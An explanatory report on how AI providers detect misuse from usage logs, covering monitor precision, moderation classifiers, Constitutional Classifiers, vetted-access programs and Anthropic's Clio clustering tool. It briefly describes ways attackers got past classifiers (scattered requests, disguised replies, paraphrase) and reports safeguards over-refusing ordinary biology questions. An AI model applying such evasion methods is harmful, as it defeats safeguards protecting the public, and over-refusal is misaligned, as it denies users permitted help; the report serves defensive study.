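# Detecting misuse of AI chatbots and agents from their usage logs, and the privacy and dual-use limits

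## What usage logs contain and why misuse is hard to find in them

Companies that run AI chatbots, called providers in this report, keep usage logs of what people ask and what the systems reply. Providers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, search these logs for misuse. Misuse means use by a person that breaks the law or the provider's usage policy, such as fraud, hacking, spam or threats. It does not include misbehaviour by the model itself, such as entering a computer nobody asked it to enter, although the two can look alike in a log.

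Automated systems called monitors do most of the searching. They read usage and score or flag it. Many monitors are classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. People read only a tiny part of that text, and the monitors largely determine which part.

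### What one entry records

A log entry consists mainly of the user's prompt and the model's reply, along with metadata. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists account details, payment information, IP address, browser, device identifiers, approximate location, the date and time of each request and the features a person uses. The table gives invented examples of how an investigator might use such fields.

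| Field | Invented example | Use in a search for misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and uploaded files | A request to scan a company's network for weaknesses | What the person wanted |
| Reply | A command with an explanation | What help the person received |
| Account | User ID, email address, payment card | Joining one person's sessions |
| Time | 02:14 on a Thursday | Spotting bursts and automated activity |
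| Connection and device | IP address, browser, device identifier | Joining accounts run by the same person |
| Product | Consumer app, coding tool or business connection | Knowing which rules apply |
| Safety scores | "Cyber misuse: 0.41" | Ranking entries for review |

A correlator is an identifier that links separate sessions, such as a user ID or payment card. AI agents, which use tools such as a browser or command line, leave a longer record called an agent transcript that includes each tool call and its result.

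The safety scores come from the provider's own monitors. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs include classifier outputs alongside prompts and responses. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, assigns severity levels to prompts and replies and uses them in a wider search for recurring patterns of abuse. Anthropic keeps classifier results even for customers whose prompts and replies it has agreed not to store, so an investigator may know that a classifier fired but be unable to read the text that triggered it.

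### Who holds the logs, and what they can examine

Providers can examine consumer chat more freely than other traffic. OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to prevent misuse by monitoring any content that people submit on its platforms. The policy does not cover content that OpenAI processes for business customers, whose contracts set the terms instead. Many of these customers use the API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. If a travel company builds a booking assistant this way, the account in the provider's log belongs to the travel company, which may be the only one that knows which traveller typed a given prompt. The travel company may keep its own log and may have to check it for misuse, because OpenAI makes customers with reduced logging responsible for their users' compliance with its policies.

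Employers hold logs too. Administrators of a ChatGPT business account can open their staff's conversations, and OpenAI supplies workspace logs that a company can feed into its tools for legal discovery, data-leak prevention and security monitoring. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a similar service that also covers transcripts of agent sessions on employees' own machines. Outside researchers mostly have only public chat datasets to work with.

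The largest gap in what a provider can see comes from zero data retention, an agreement under which the provider does not store a customer's inputs and outputs after processing. A monitor can still check each request as it is processed, but no record is kept for later comparison with other requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for these customers evaluate each interaction individually, and previews a system that looks for patterns across related interactions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a comparable arrangement. Both designs let automated monitors read stored traffic while the customer controls the storage or the encryption keys, and neither requires the provider's staff to see the text. The customer is then largely responsible for working out whether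 an alert is real.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic tool that groups conversations by topic. The published results leave out business and API customers, although Anthropic's safety staff do run the tool on some API traffic. The paper's examples of misuse therefore come from consumer chat and might not resemble misuse inside companies.

### Three kinds of misuse

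Anyone can recognise some misuse by reading a single conversation. For example, a person might ask for working ransomware or for a threatening letter to a named neighbour.

Other misuse can be found only by comparing many accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large cluster, or group of similar conversations, in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's usage policy. Staff investigated the accounts, found that they were part of a coordinated operation, and removed them.

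A person can also split a harmful task across separate sessions. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) gives the example of a phishing kit, a set of materials for stealing passwords. The person asks for help with a website migration, then for a password-reset email, then for a clean-up of demonstration content. Each request has an ordinary explanation, but together the results make a usable kit. In the setting the paper studies, the model has no memory of earlier sessions, while the person keeps all its output.

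Real cases do not always keep to these boundaries. Someone can divide a task and also spread it over several accounts, a case that Isak and Dressman leave to future work. Anthropic reports seeing thieves use customers' stolen credentials, in which case the log shows the victim's account. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes another example, an attack that sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will get through. An investigator can learn little from one of these failed attempts without seeing the others from the same source.

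### Dual use, in requests and in monitoring

Even someone who reads a whole conversation may be unable to tell whether it is misuse. Some requests are dual-use, meaning the answer serves both legitimate and harmful ends. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) sort prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, and compare two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one that reads like an engineering exercise and refused the one that begins "Tell me how to", though either could have come from a fireworks technician or from someone planning harm.

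An investigator who reads the log later works from the same words. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their tool cannot definitively establish a user's intent. Unclear intent also makes monitors harder to evaluate, because someone has to label the test examples. Yuan and colleagues note that their intent classifier was cautious and labelled some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

"Dual use" also describes the monitoring itself, which can protect people or serve surveillance, censorship or attack. Anthropic runs its tool Clio both with and without privacy protections. When the company studies general trends, Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts and removes summaries with private details. For safety investigations, the company turns these protections off so that staff can trace a pattern to the accounts behind it. Tamkin and colleagues warn that such tools could interfere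 with privacy and civil liberties, and Anthropic lets only a small number of authorised staff see the traceable results.

### Why providers search logs when models already refuse

Providers train models to refuse harmful requests and test them before release, but logs are still useful, partly because a refusal often depends on wording, as the two pyrotechnic prompts show. OpenAI has since moved to a training method that rewards safe and helpful answers and puts less weight on guessing the user's intent. Yuan and colleagues found that this made answers to dual-use prompts safer. However, *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a later test of how models handle matched versions of the same task, found that models can still change their behaviour after a minor paraphrase. A person who meets a refusal can rephrase and try again, and the failed attempts stay in the log.

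Whether a model refuses also depends on the information it has, normally just the current conversation. In the spam operation, that information did not include other accounts' requests for the same keywords or the previous week's session that produced the matching email. Each request was acceptable by itself, so better refusals would not have caught the operation.

Tamkin and colleagues point out a different weakness in testing before release, which is that testers can look only for problems they think of. For example, Anthropic launched computer use, a feature that let Claude operate a desktop, in October 2024. According to Anthropic, tests before the launch revealed that the feature could increase spam production, and the company built new detection methods in response. After the launch, its staff still ran Clio over a large sample of computer-use conversations to look for harms they had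 not foreseen, and took action against some accounts.

### Recall, precision and the base rate

Three numbers describe how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of real misuse the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are misuse, and it matters most to the person who reads them. Reviewers can estimate precision from the flagged items they check. Recall is harder to estimate because nobody has a full count of the misuse the monitor missed, so researchers usually measure it on test sets where they know which items are misuse.

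Precision depends on the monitor and also on how common misuse is, which statisticians call the base rate. Let N be the number of conversations, p the share that are misuse, r the recall and f the false positive rate. The monitor correctly flags N × p × r conversations and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × f. Dividing the correct flags by all flags, N cancels out:

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

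This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, applied to an alert.

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations and 1 in 100,000 is misuse. The log then contains 100 cases of misuse, and a monitor with 90% recall finds 90 of them. The number of harmless conversations it also sends to reviewers depends on its false positive rate.

| False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
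|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations gives its reviewers roughly 1,100 false alarms for every real case it catches. Better recall barely improves precision. If the monitor with the 0.01% false-positive rate caught all 100 real cases instead of 90, its precision would rise only from 8.3% to 9.1%.

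If each alert took a reviewer five minutes, reviewing the alerts would take more than 8,300 hours for the monitor with the 1% rate and about 91 hours for the one with the 0.01% rate. A small team could manage 91 hours, but eleven out of twelve alerts would still concern people who had done nothing wrong, so a provider that automatically banned every flagged account would mostly punish innocent users. Tamkin and colleagues state that Anthropic does not take automated action based solely on Clio's clusters.

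Computer security researchers described this problem long before chatbots existed. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produced a million audit records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 of the other records, a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson believed that a security officer would soon learn to ignore every alarm from such a system, even when there was time to investigate.

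The rate of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption for this example, and the true rate varies by type of harm. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were misuse, as might be true of ordinary spam, the monitor with the 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 8.3% instead of 0.09%. Precision is lowest for rare and serious harms. Clio offers little help with these because it finds patterns across many conversations and can miss a single extreme case.

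For the same reason, a good score on a test set can mislead. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) note that misuse is rare in real use but common in benchmarks designed to study it. Half of the transcripts in one part of their benchmark are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 99% there, compared with 0.09% in the example above. Because the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall, also shifts with the share of harmful examples, they instead report recall at a false positive rate below 10%. This makes monitors easier to compare, but 10% is still high. Over 10 million harmless conversations, it would allow a million false alerts, more than any provider could plausibly send to human reviewers.

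The meaning of a false positive rate also depends on what the monitor counts as one item. Suppose a monitor checks a harmless session at 1,000 points, with a 0.01% chance of a false alert at each. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alert in the session is about 9.5% (1 − 0.9999^1000). Errors within a session probably cluster, which would lower this figure, but long sessions still give the monitor many chances to be wrong. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) raises this concern about a test set with harmless sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens.

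False alerts also affect some users more than others. When Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a second model's judgement, they found that the classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because these contain so much personal information. The classifiers also wrongly flagged programming questions related to security and the combat statistics of creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons.

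## Judging one conversation at a time

The simplest monitors match text or files against a list without interpreting their meaning. A keyword filter searches a message for listed words or patterns and returns any matches. It takes almost no computing power, and anyone can see why it flagged a message. However, it cannot distinguish a threat to kill someone from a programmer's question about how to kill a process, and a person can avoid it by misspelling a word or using a different language.

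Hash matching works on files. A program turns an uploaded image into a short code, called a hash, and looks for it in a database of hashes of known images. Anthropic uses this method on its own products to find child sexual abuse material. It takes little computation, and a match is strong evidence because someone has already identified the original image. But a new image produces no match, and the method is of little use for chat text because people rarely write the same thing the same way twice.

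### Trained classifiers and prompted judges

A trained moderation classifier is usually a small language model trained further on labelled examples. It takes a prompt, with or without its reply, and returns a category and often a score. *ExpGuard* (2026), a study of moderation in specialised fields, describes several that anyone can download. BeaverDam, for example, sorts replies into 14 categories of harm. WildGuard classifies whether the request is malicious, whether the reply is risky and whether the model refused, which lets an investigator separate failed attempts from successful ones. These classifiers need fairly little computing power, but they apply only the rules reflected in their training data, so a change of policy usually requires new examples and more training.

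A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives a conversation and a written policy and returns a verdict, often with reasons. Staff can change its rules by editing the policy. It costs more to run because a second large model has to read everything. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, the expense and delay often make a judge impractical for checking every step of an agent's work. Anthropic uses both kinds and can run several at once, each for a particular type of harm.

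*Safety-Flag* (2026) compared general-purpose models with trained classifiers on the same test items.

| Moderator | Harmless items wrongly flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |

The general-purpose models wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless items, and WildGuard, a far smaller model than most of today's chatbots, did better on both counts. Part of its advantage may come from overlap between some of the benchmarks and the classifiers' training data. The best general-purpose model also did better than the average suggests. The general-purpose models' scores were less reliable too, with a typical gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.21, compared with 0.08 to 0.18 for the trained models.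 This matters to a provider that has to choose the score that triggers an alert.

Real conversations are probably easier to judge than benchmark items, but even ShieldGemma's 3.8% is far too high for a system that screens all of a provider's traffic on its own.

### Screening in two stages

If a provider cannot afford to run a strong classifier on every conversation, it can run a cheap one first and pass only the suspicious conversations to the strong one. The cheap classifier can raise many false alarms, because an alarm leads only to a second check. But the strong classifier never sees the misuse that the cheap one misses. If the cheap classifier catches 95% of misuse and the strong one catches 95% of the misuse it receives, together they catch about 90%.

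Let c₁ be the cost of the first stage per exchange, c₂ the cost of the second, and e the share of exchanges that the first stage passes on. The average cost is then:

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original version, which had one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples, using a "constitution" that sets out permitted and forbidden content. This version increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Attackers could get past it by scattering a request through harmless material, or by having the model answer in disguised language that looked innocent to the reply classifier, which did not see the prompt.

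In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute than their own version of the older design. They then added a first-stage classifier that used about a third as much compute as the exchange classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. By the formula above, the average compute was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of that needed to run the exchange classifier on everything. The first stage made up 77% of that average, so further savings had to come from there.

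The final version uses an activation probe as its first stage. The probe reads the internal state that the model has already computed while writing the reply, so it adds almost no computation. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, which lowers the average computation to roughly 0.055, an eighth of the previous figure. The second stage is a classifier, a fine-tuned copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system then adds the two raw scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45, and refuses if the total is too high. This works well because the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic puts the total extra computation at about 1%.

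| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | High-risk flaws per 1,000 attacks | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 0.05% figure comes from a month in which the system scored real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without blocking anything. It counts every query the system would have refused, including real attacks, so the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%. About 1 in 110 of the exchanges that the probe passed on would have ended in a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with 0.38% for the 2025 version, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries, so much of the improvement probably came from retraining and different thresholds.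 Even at 0.05%, 10 million queries would produce about 5,000 refusals.

OpenAI also screens biology in two stages, but its first stage is a fast classifier that checks only whether the content is about biology. An attacker then has to hide the subject as well as the purpose. The second stage also has to review harmless biology content, such as students' homework.

### How well the system resisted attack

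To test the system, Anthropic invited people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. Participants tried to get answers to eight weapons-related questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a flaw as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of these with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, participants found one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found a strategy that reached that level of detail on all eight questions.

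These results are good, but a rate estimated from one flaw is uncertain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 flaws on average. If flaws turned up independently, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence that the final system is more robust than the intermediate ones is even weaker. The tests also differed in their questions, their rewards and the model being protected.

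A bounty also attracts only some of the people who might attack a system. Participants found no universal jailbreak against the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore limited evidence that none exists. All the tests concerned weapons, so they do not show how well the same design would catch fraud or harassment, where the line between permitted and forbidden text is different.

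### Blocking an answer and reviewing it later

Constitutional Classifiers judge a reply while the model is still writing it, which is harder than judging a finished one. Two replies can open with the same harmless sentences before one turns dangerous. If developers label whole exchanges and use ordinary training, a probe learns to give the shared opening a score of about 50%. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight in training to the passages where the probe was most confident of harm, which let a harmless opening keep a low score. They also averaged scores across neighbouring tokens to stop one odd word from triggering a refusal.

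A provider can respond to a live alert by stopping the reply, handing the request to a less capable model, or adding instructions that steer the answer. Anthropic adds such instructions when a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware.

When a provider reviews stored logs, a slower model can read the finished conversation, compare it with the account's earlier activity and read it again after a policy change. But by then the person already has the answer. A false alert during a conversation interrupts an innocent user at once, while a false alert in a log takes up a reviewer's time and may expose a private conversation to a stranger. Live blocking therefore makes most sense where a single answer could do serious harm, as with weapons. Later review suits spam and many kinds of fraud, where the damage builds up over many messages.

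### Requests that defenders and attackers share

More time and a better classifier help little with dual-use requests, where the harm depends on the person's purpose. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* classifies security tasks this way. It treats writing a patch as always harmless, stealing credentials as always harmful, and scanning a network or testing its defences as harmful only if the person has a malicious purpose.

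Biology has the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that researchers who make live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating the parts of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. According to Anthropic, sophisticated attackers exploit this overlap by presenting dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

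A person's claim to have a legitimate purpose is weak evidence that they do. By Bayes' rule, a statement such as "I am authorised to test this system" changes the odds of misuse only if attackers and defenders make it at different rates. If 60% of each group would write it, the monitor learns nothing from it. Anyone can type it, and attackers who have been refused have a good reason to try it. An admission of bad intent is much stronger evidence, because few defenders would write one. Accordingly, Anthropic's access program for security professionals forbids any request with stated malicious intent, even from customers it has already checked.

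When a monitor cannot separate the two groups, the provider has to choose which one to inconvenience. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model with safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. At launch, a pseudonymous tester, seconds0, put 120 ordinary exam questions to Fable 5, and the safeguards blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology. The test was small and informal, but Anthropic had also expected many false positives. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In August 2026, it reported that biology-related switches to the weaker model had fallen by about 85%.

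The improvement mostly helped students, patients and clinicians. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Probes may make this problem worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probes flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. OpenAI similarly acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its own safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

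Security researchers have met even stricter limits. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by default answered 1.5% of a set of advanced requests, such as linking several software flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved organisations, answered 95%.

### Vetted access and what it costs

Providers have responded by checking the person or organisation behind the account. A verified identity is better evidence than a user's claim in a prompt because it is harder to fake and gives the provider someone to hold responsible. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) reports that the default model refused to write a working demonstration of a published software flaw, but the same model wrote it for a verified defender. It refused even the verified defender when the next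 request was to run the demonstration against a live system, and only the more specialised model complied.

The main security programs now have several levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI set out as follows.

| Program and level | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response |
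| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only, with US government involvement in the review | Authorised tests of power grids and other critical systems |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, businesses and governments | Malware analysis, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses only | Authorised attack tests, vulnerability research |

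Applicants give up a good deal of privacy. Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For individuals applying to OpenAI, Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check and bank-style "know your customer" checks. Businesses may have to go through Persona, an identity-checking firm, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Anthropic also requires members to let it retain their data, unless their organisation has an exemption, and OpenAI's approval does not include zero data retention. The people whose work looks most suspicious in a log therefore have to identify themselves and, in most cases, let the provider keep a record of that work.

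The checks also favour established organisations. A small testing firm without recognised credentials can get Anthropic's Red Team Access only if it has been in business for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can supply a recent client reference or similar document. Anthropic aims to answer these applications within two weeks but is currently taking longer. Independent researchers cannot apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red. The lower level, Daybreak Blue, may not help them much. Axios reported that GPT-5.6 Sol answered only 2% of the advanced requests for Daybreak Blue users, barely more than for everyone else. On OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue approval does not loosen the safeguards.

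Biology programs work in a similar way. Anthropic has introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program with more permissive biology safeguards. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to prove their identity and scientific purpose, name someone to oversee how they handle insider threats, and report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

Those last conditions are needed because an identity check confirms who someone is but cannot predict what they, or a colleague, will do with the access. A thief could also take over an approved account, which is presumably one reason OpenAI requires individuals to sign in with a physical security key. Monitoring has to continue after approval, and the remaining limits may be weak. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes getting approval from Anthropic within days of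 registering, on the understanding that ransomware was still off limits, but found that restriction closer to a suggestion than a firm control.

Verification can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue users, and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

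## Grouping conversations to find coordinated abuse

Tamkin and colleagues describe a spam operation whose warning sign was that many accounts made nearly the same request. Clio, which Anthropic announced in December 2024 and had renamed Anthropic Insights by August 2026, reveals this kind of repetition.

Anthropic already had keyword lists and classifiers for spam. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, which draws on interviews with Clio's developers, calls these methods "top-down" because staff have to decide beforehand what to look for. Clio works from the bottom up, grouping conversations by what people are discussing, and staff then look through the groups for anything that seems wrong.

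### From conversations to clusters

Clio starts with a sample of conversations. Staff can narrow the sample by having a small model answer a yes-or-no question about each one, such as whether it concerns US politics.

A model then reads each conversation and records several attributes, which Tamkin and colleagues call facets. These can include the language, the number of turns and a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is. Clio typically groups conversations by a description of what the user wanted, which the model writes in English, in at most two sentences, without names or other proper nouns. Here are seven invented conversations, each from a different account.

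| Account | Request | Description | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 search keywords for a roof-repair site | Generate search keywords about roof repair | (9, 1) |
| B | A table of search phrases about mending roofs | Generate search phrases about roof repair | (8, 2) |
| C | Roof-repair keywords, requested in Spanish | Generate search keywords about roof repairs | (9, 2) |
| D | Keywords for the user's own bakery | Generate search keywords for a bakery | (7, 3) |
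| E | Help with a Python function that sorts badly | Fix an error in a sorting program | (1, 8) |
| F | Help with a web page that will not load | Fix an error in web page code | (2, 9) |
| G | A threatening letter to a named neighbour | Write a threatening letter to a neighbour | (2, 3) |

The last column shows a simplified version of the next step, in which an embedding model turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar vectors. Clio's vectors have 768 numbers, but this example uses two. A keyword filter written for English would have missed account C, but the vector for C's English description is very close to A's.

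Clio groups the vectors with k-means, a standard method for dividing points into k clusters. The program picks k starting centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats both steps until no point changes cluster. The aim is to make this total as small as possible, where xᵢ is a conversation's vector and cᵢ is the centre of its cluster:

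total = Σ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²

Suppose k is 2 and the starting centres are A and E. Accounts B, C and D join A, and F joins E. The threatening letter is far from every other conversation, but k-means assigns every conversation to a cluster. The letter's squared distance is 53 from A and 26 from E, so it joins the programmers in E's cluster. The centres then move to (8.25, 2) and (1.67, 6.67), no conversation changes cluster, and the process stops.

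Next, a more capable model gives each cluster a two-sentence summary and a name of at most ten words. It reads a random sample of 50 descriptions from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones from outside, which helps it choose a name that distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. The two clusters here might be named "Generate search keywords for business websites" and "Fix errors in computer code".

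A real run can produce thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It converts the cluster names and summaries into vectors and sorts them into neighbourhoods of about 40. A model proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to a category and renames the categories to suit their final contents. With L levels in total, the target number of clusters shrinks by the same ratio at each level:

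nₗ / nₗ₋₁ = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

A three-level hierarchy, for example, would group 1,000 clusters into 100 categories, and those into 10. The keyword cluster might fall under "Create marketing content", alongside clusters about product descriptions and social media captions.

Staff can browse the result as a tree or as a map, coloured by features such as growth rate or safety classifier scores. According to Platformer, popular topics often link to one another on the map, while less popular ones tend to appear as islands, as the spam network did.

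### Four privacy layers and the version for safety staff

When Anthropic studies general usage, Clio has four layers of privacy protection:

1. The model that describes each conversation has instructions to leave out personal details.
2. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. The model that names and summarises the clusters also has instructions to leave out private information.
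4. Another model rates each name and summary from 1 to 5 for privacy, and Clio removes any that contain private information. A text that could identify a particular company or school gets a 2, which is a failing score.

None of these layers is perfect, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack that tries to extract private information from summaries of this kind.

When Anthropic runs Clio for safety, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final audit, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls this "a different version of Clio".

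Investigators have good reasons to want these changes. A spam ring of four accounts could fall below the minimum size. A cluster about imitating one bank's website could fail the audit because it identifies the bank, which an investigator would want to know. Staff also cannot suspend accounts without knowing which ones are in the cluster.

A research run would probably discard both clusters in the invented batch as too small. In a safety run, an investigator could open the keyword cluster and look at its four accounts. Suppose A, B and C joined on the same morning and have asked only for roofing keywords, while D has six months of conversations about bread, tax and a child's homework. The investigator would have good reason to look further into A, B and C and leave D alone.

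Anthropic's assurance that employees see only broad patterns therefore applies to research runs. In a safety run, privacy depends much more on the company's rules about who may see the results. Both kinds of run exclude some accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero data retention, so misuse through those accounts would not appear in any cluster.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic identified the spam network in late September 2024. Platformer reports that the accounts requested almost nothing but search-engine text and worded their prompts carefully, apparently to get past Anthropic's usual filters.

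Another cluster contained many accounts that used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic's policy forbids this content, but Tamkin and colleagues write that the company does not generally remove an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were working together.

Clio also drew attention to heavy traffic from several accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude without permission. That investigation probably relied on more than conversation topics, since a reseller's customers could ask about anything.

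Anthropic has used Clio to look for new kinds of misuse around the 2024 US elections as well as the computer-use launch. In the months before the vote, it used a screening question to select conversations even loosely related to American politics. Many of the resulting clusters were harmless, such as people asking how the political system works. Others led to more Clio runs, limited manual review and the removal of some accounts. Most of the activity Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its policy forbids.

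These cases are good evidence that grouping conversations can reveal coordinated misuse that simpler tools would miss. For instance, several of the operations used formats that a search for matching text would not have caught. But Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many accounts were involved, how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent, or how many operations Clio missed. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can estimate Clio's recall or precision.

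Anthropic has continued to use Clio in investigations. The AI Incident Database's entry on the company's March 2025 misuse report lists Clio among the techniques for finding abuse, along with hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises summaries of many interactions. Clusters are only one source of leads. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources.

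### Accuracy and cost

To test the whole process, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio described the chats, grouped them and assigned each group to one of the topics. It placed 94% of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language.

A second test used 19,488 synthetic chats on concerning subjects such as making illegal drugs, the kind of content that matters most to a misuse investigator. Accuracy fell from 94% to 84% across 18 topics. Tamkin and colleagues think part of the drop came from Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also lowered the quality of the test chats, and that overlapping topics probably contributed.

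Both tests were also easier than finding a spam ring. The first set averaged nearly 1,000 conversations per topic, and the testers gave Clio the correct list of topics for the final step. A real ring might account for a few hundred conversations out of a million, on a subject that many innocent people also ask about.

Anthropic's staff also read 200 real conversations, half of which the company's safety systems had flagged, and judged 96% of Clio's descriptions of them accurate. The main errors were in long conversations about several topics, where the model left out some of the requests. It usually kept the more harmful ones, which matter most for detecting misuse. In a separate check of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there.

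These figures date from 2024, when Anthropic said it planned to move Clio to newer models. They apply only to descriptions of a conversation's topic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the original paper did not validate questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state.

Clio is cheap to run. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues estimated that it cost $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, including $45 for reading and describing them. At that rate, 10 million conversations would cost about $4,900. But they assumed an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation, and the cost of reading rises with length. At the same prices, reading an agent transcript of 100,000 tokens would cost about 2.5 cents, roughly 50 times the total cost for an average chat.

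### Checking the classifiers

Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its existing safety classifiers. It took 500,000 conversations from autumn 2024 and had a Claude model score each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. Anthropic then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

The correlation between the two was 0.71, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.71 squared is about 0.5). The clusters where the two disagreed were useful for finding likely classifier errors. The classifiers were probably raising false alarms in clusters that they flagged often but the model scored low, and probably missing misuse in clusters that the model scored high but they rarely flagged.

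This is how Anthropic found the false alarms on CVs and Dungeons & Dragons statistics. The classifiers also flagged too many conversations about choosing profile pictures. Platformer reports that the safety team refined its classifiers after learning about the Dungeons & Dragons problem.

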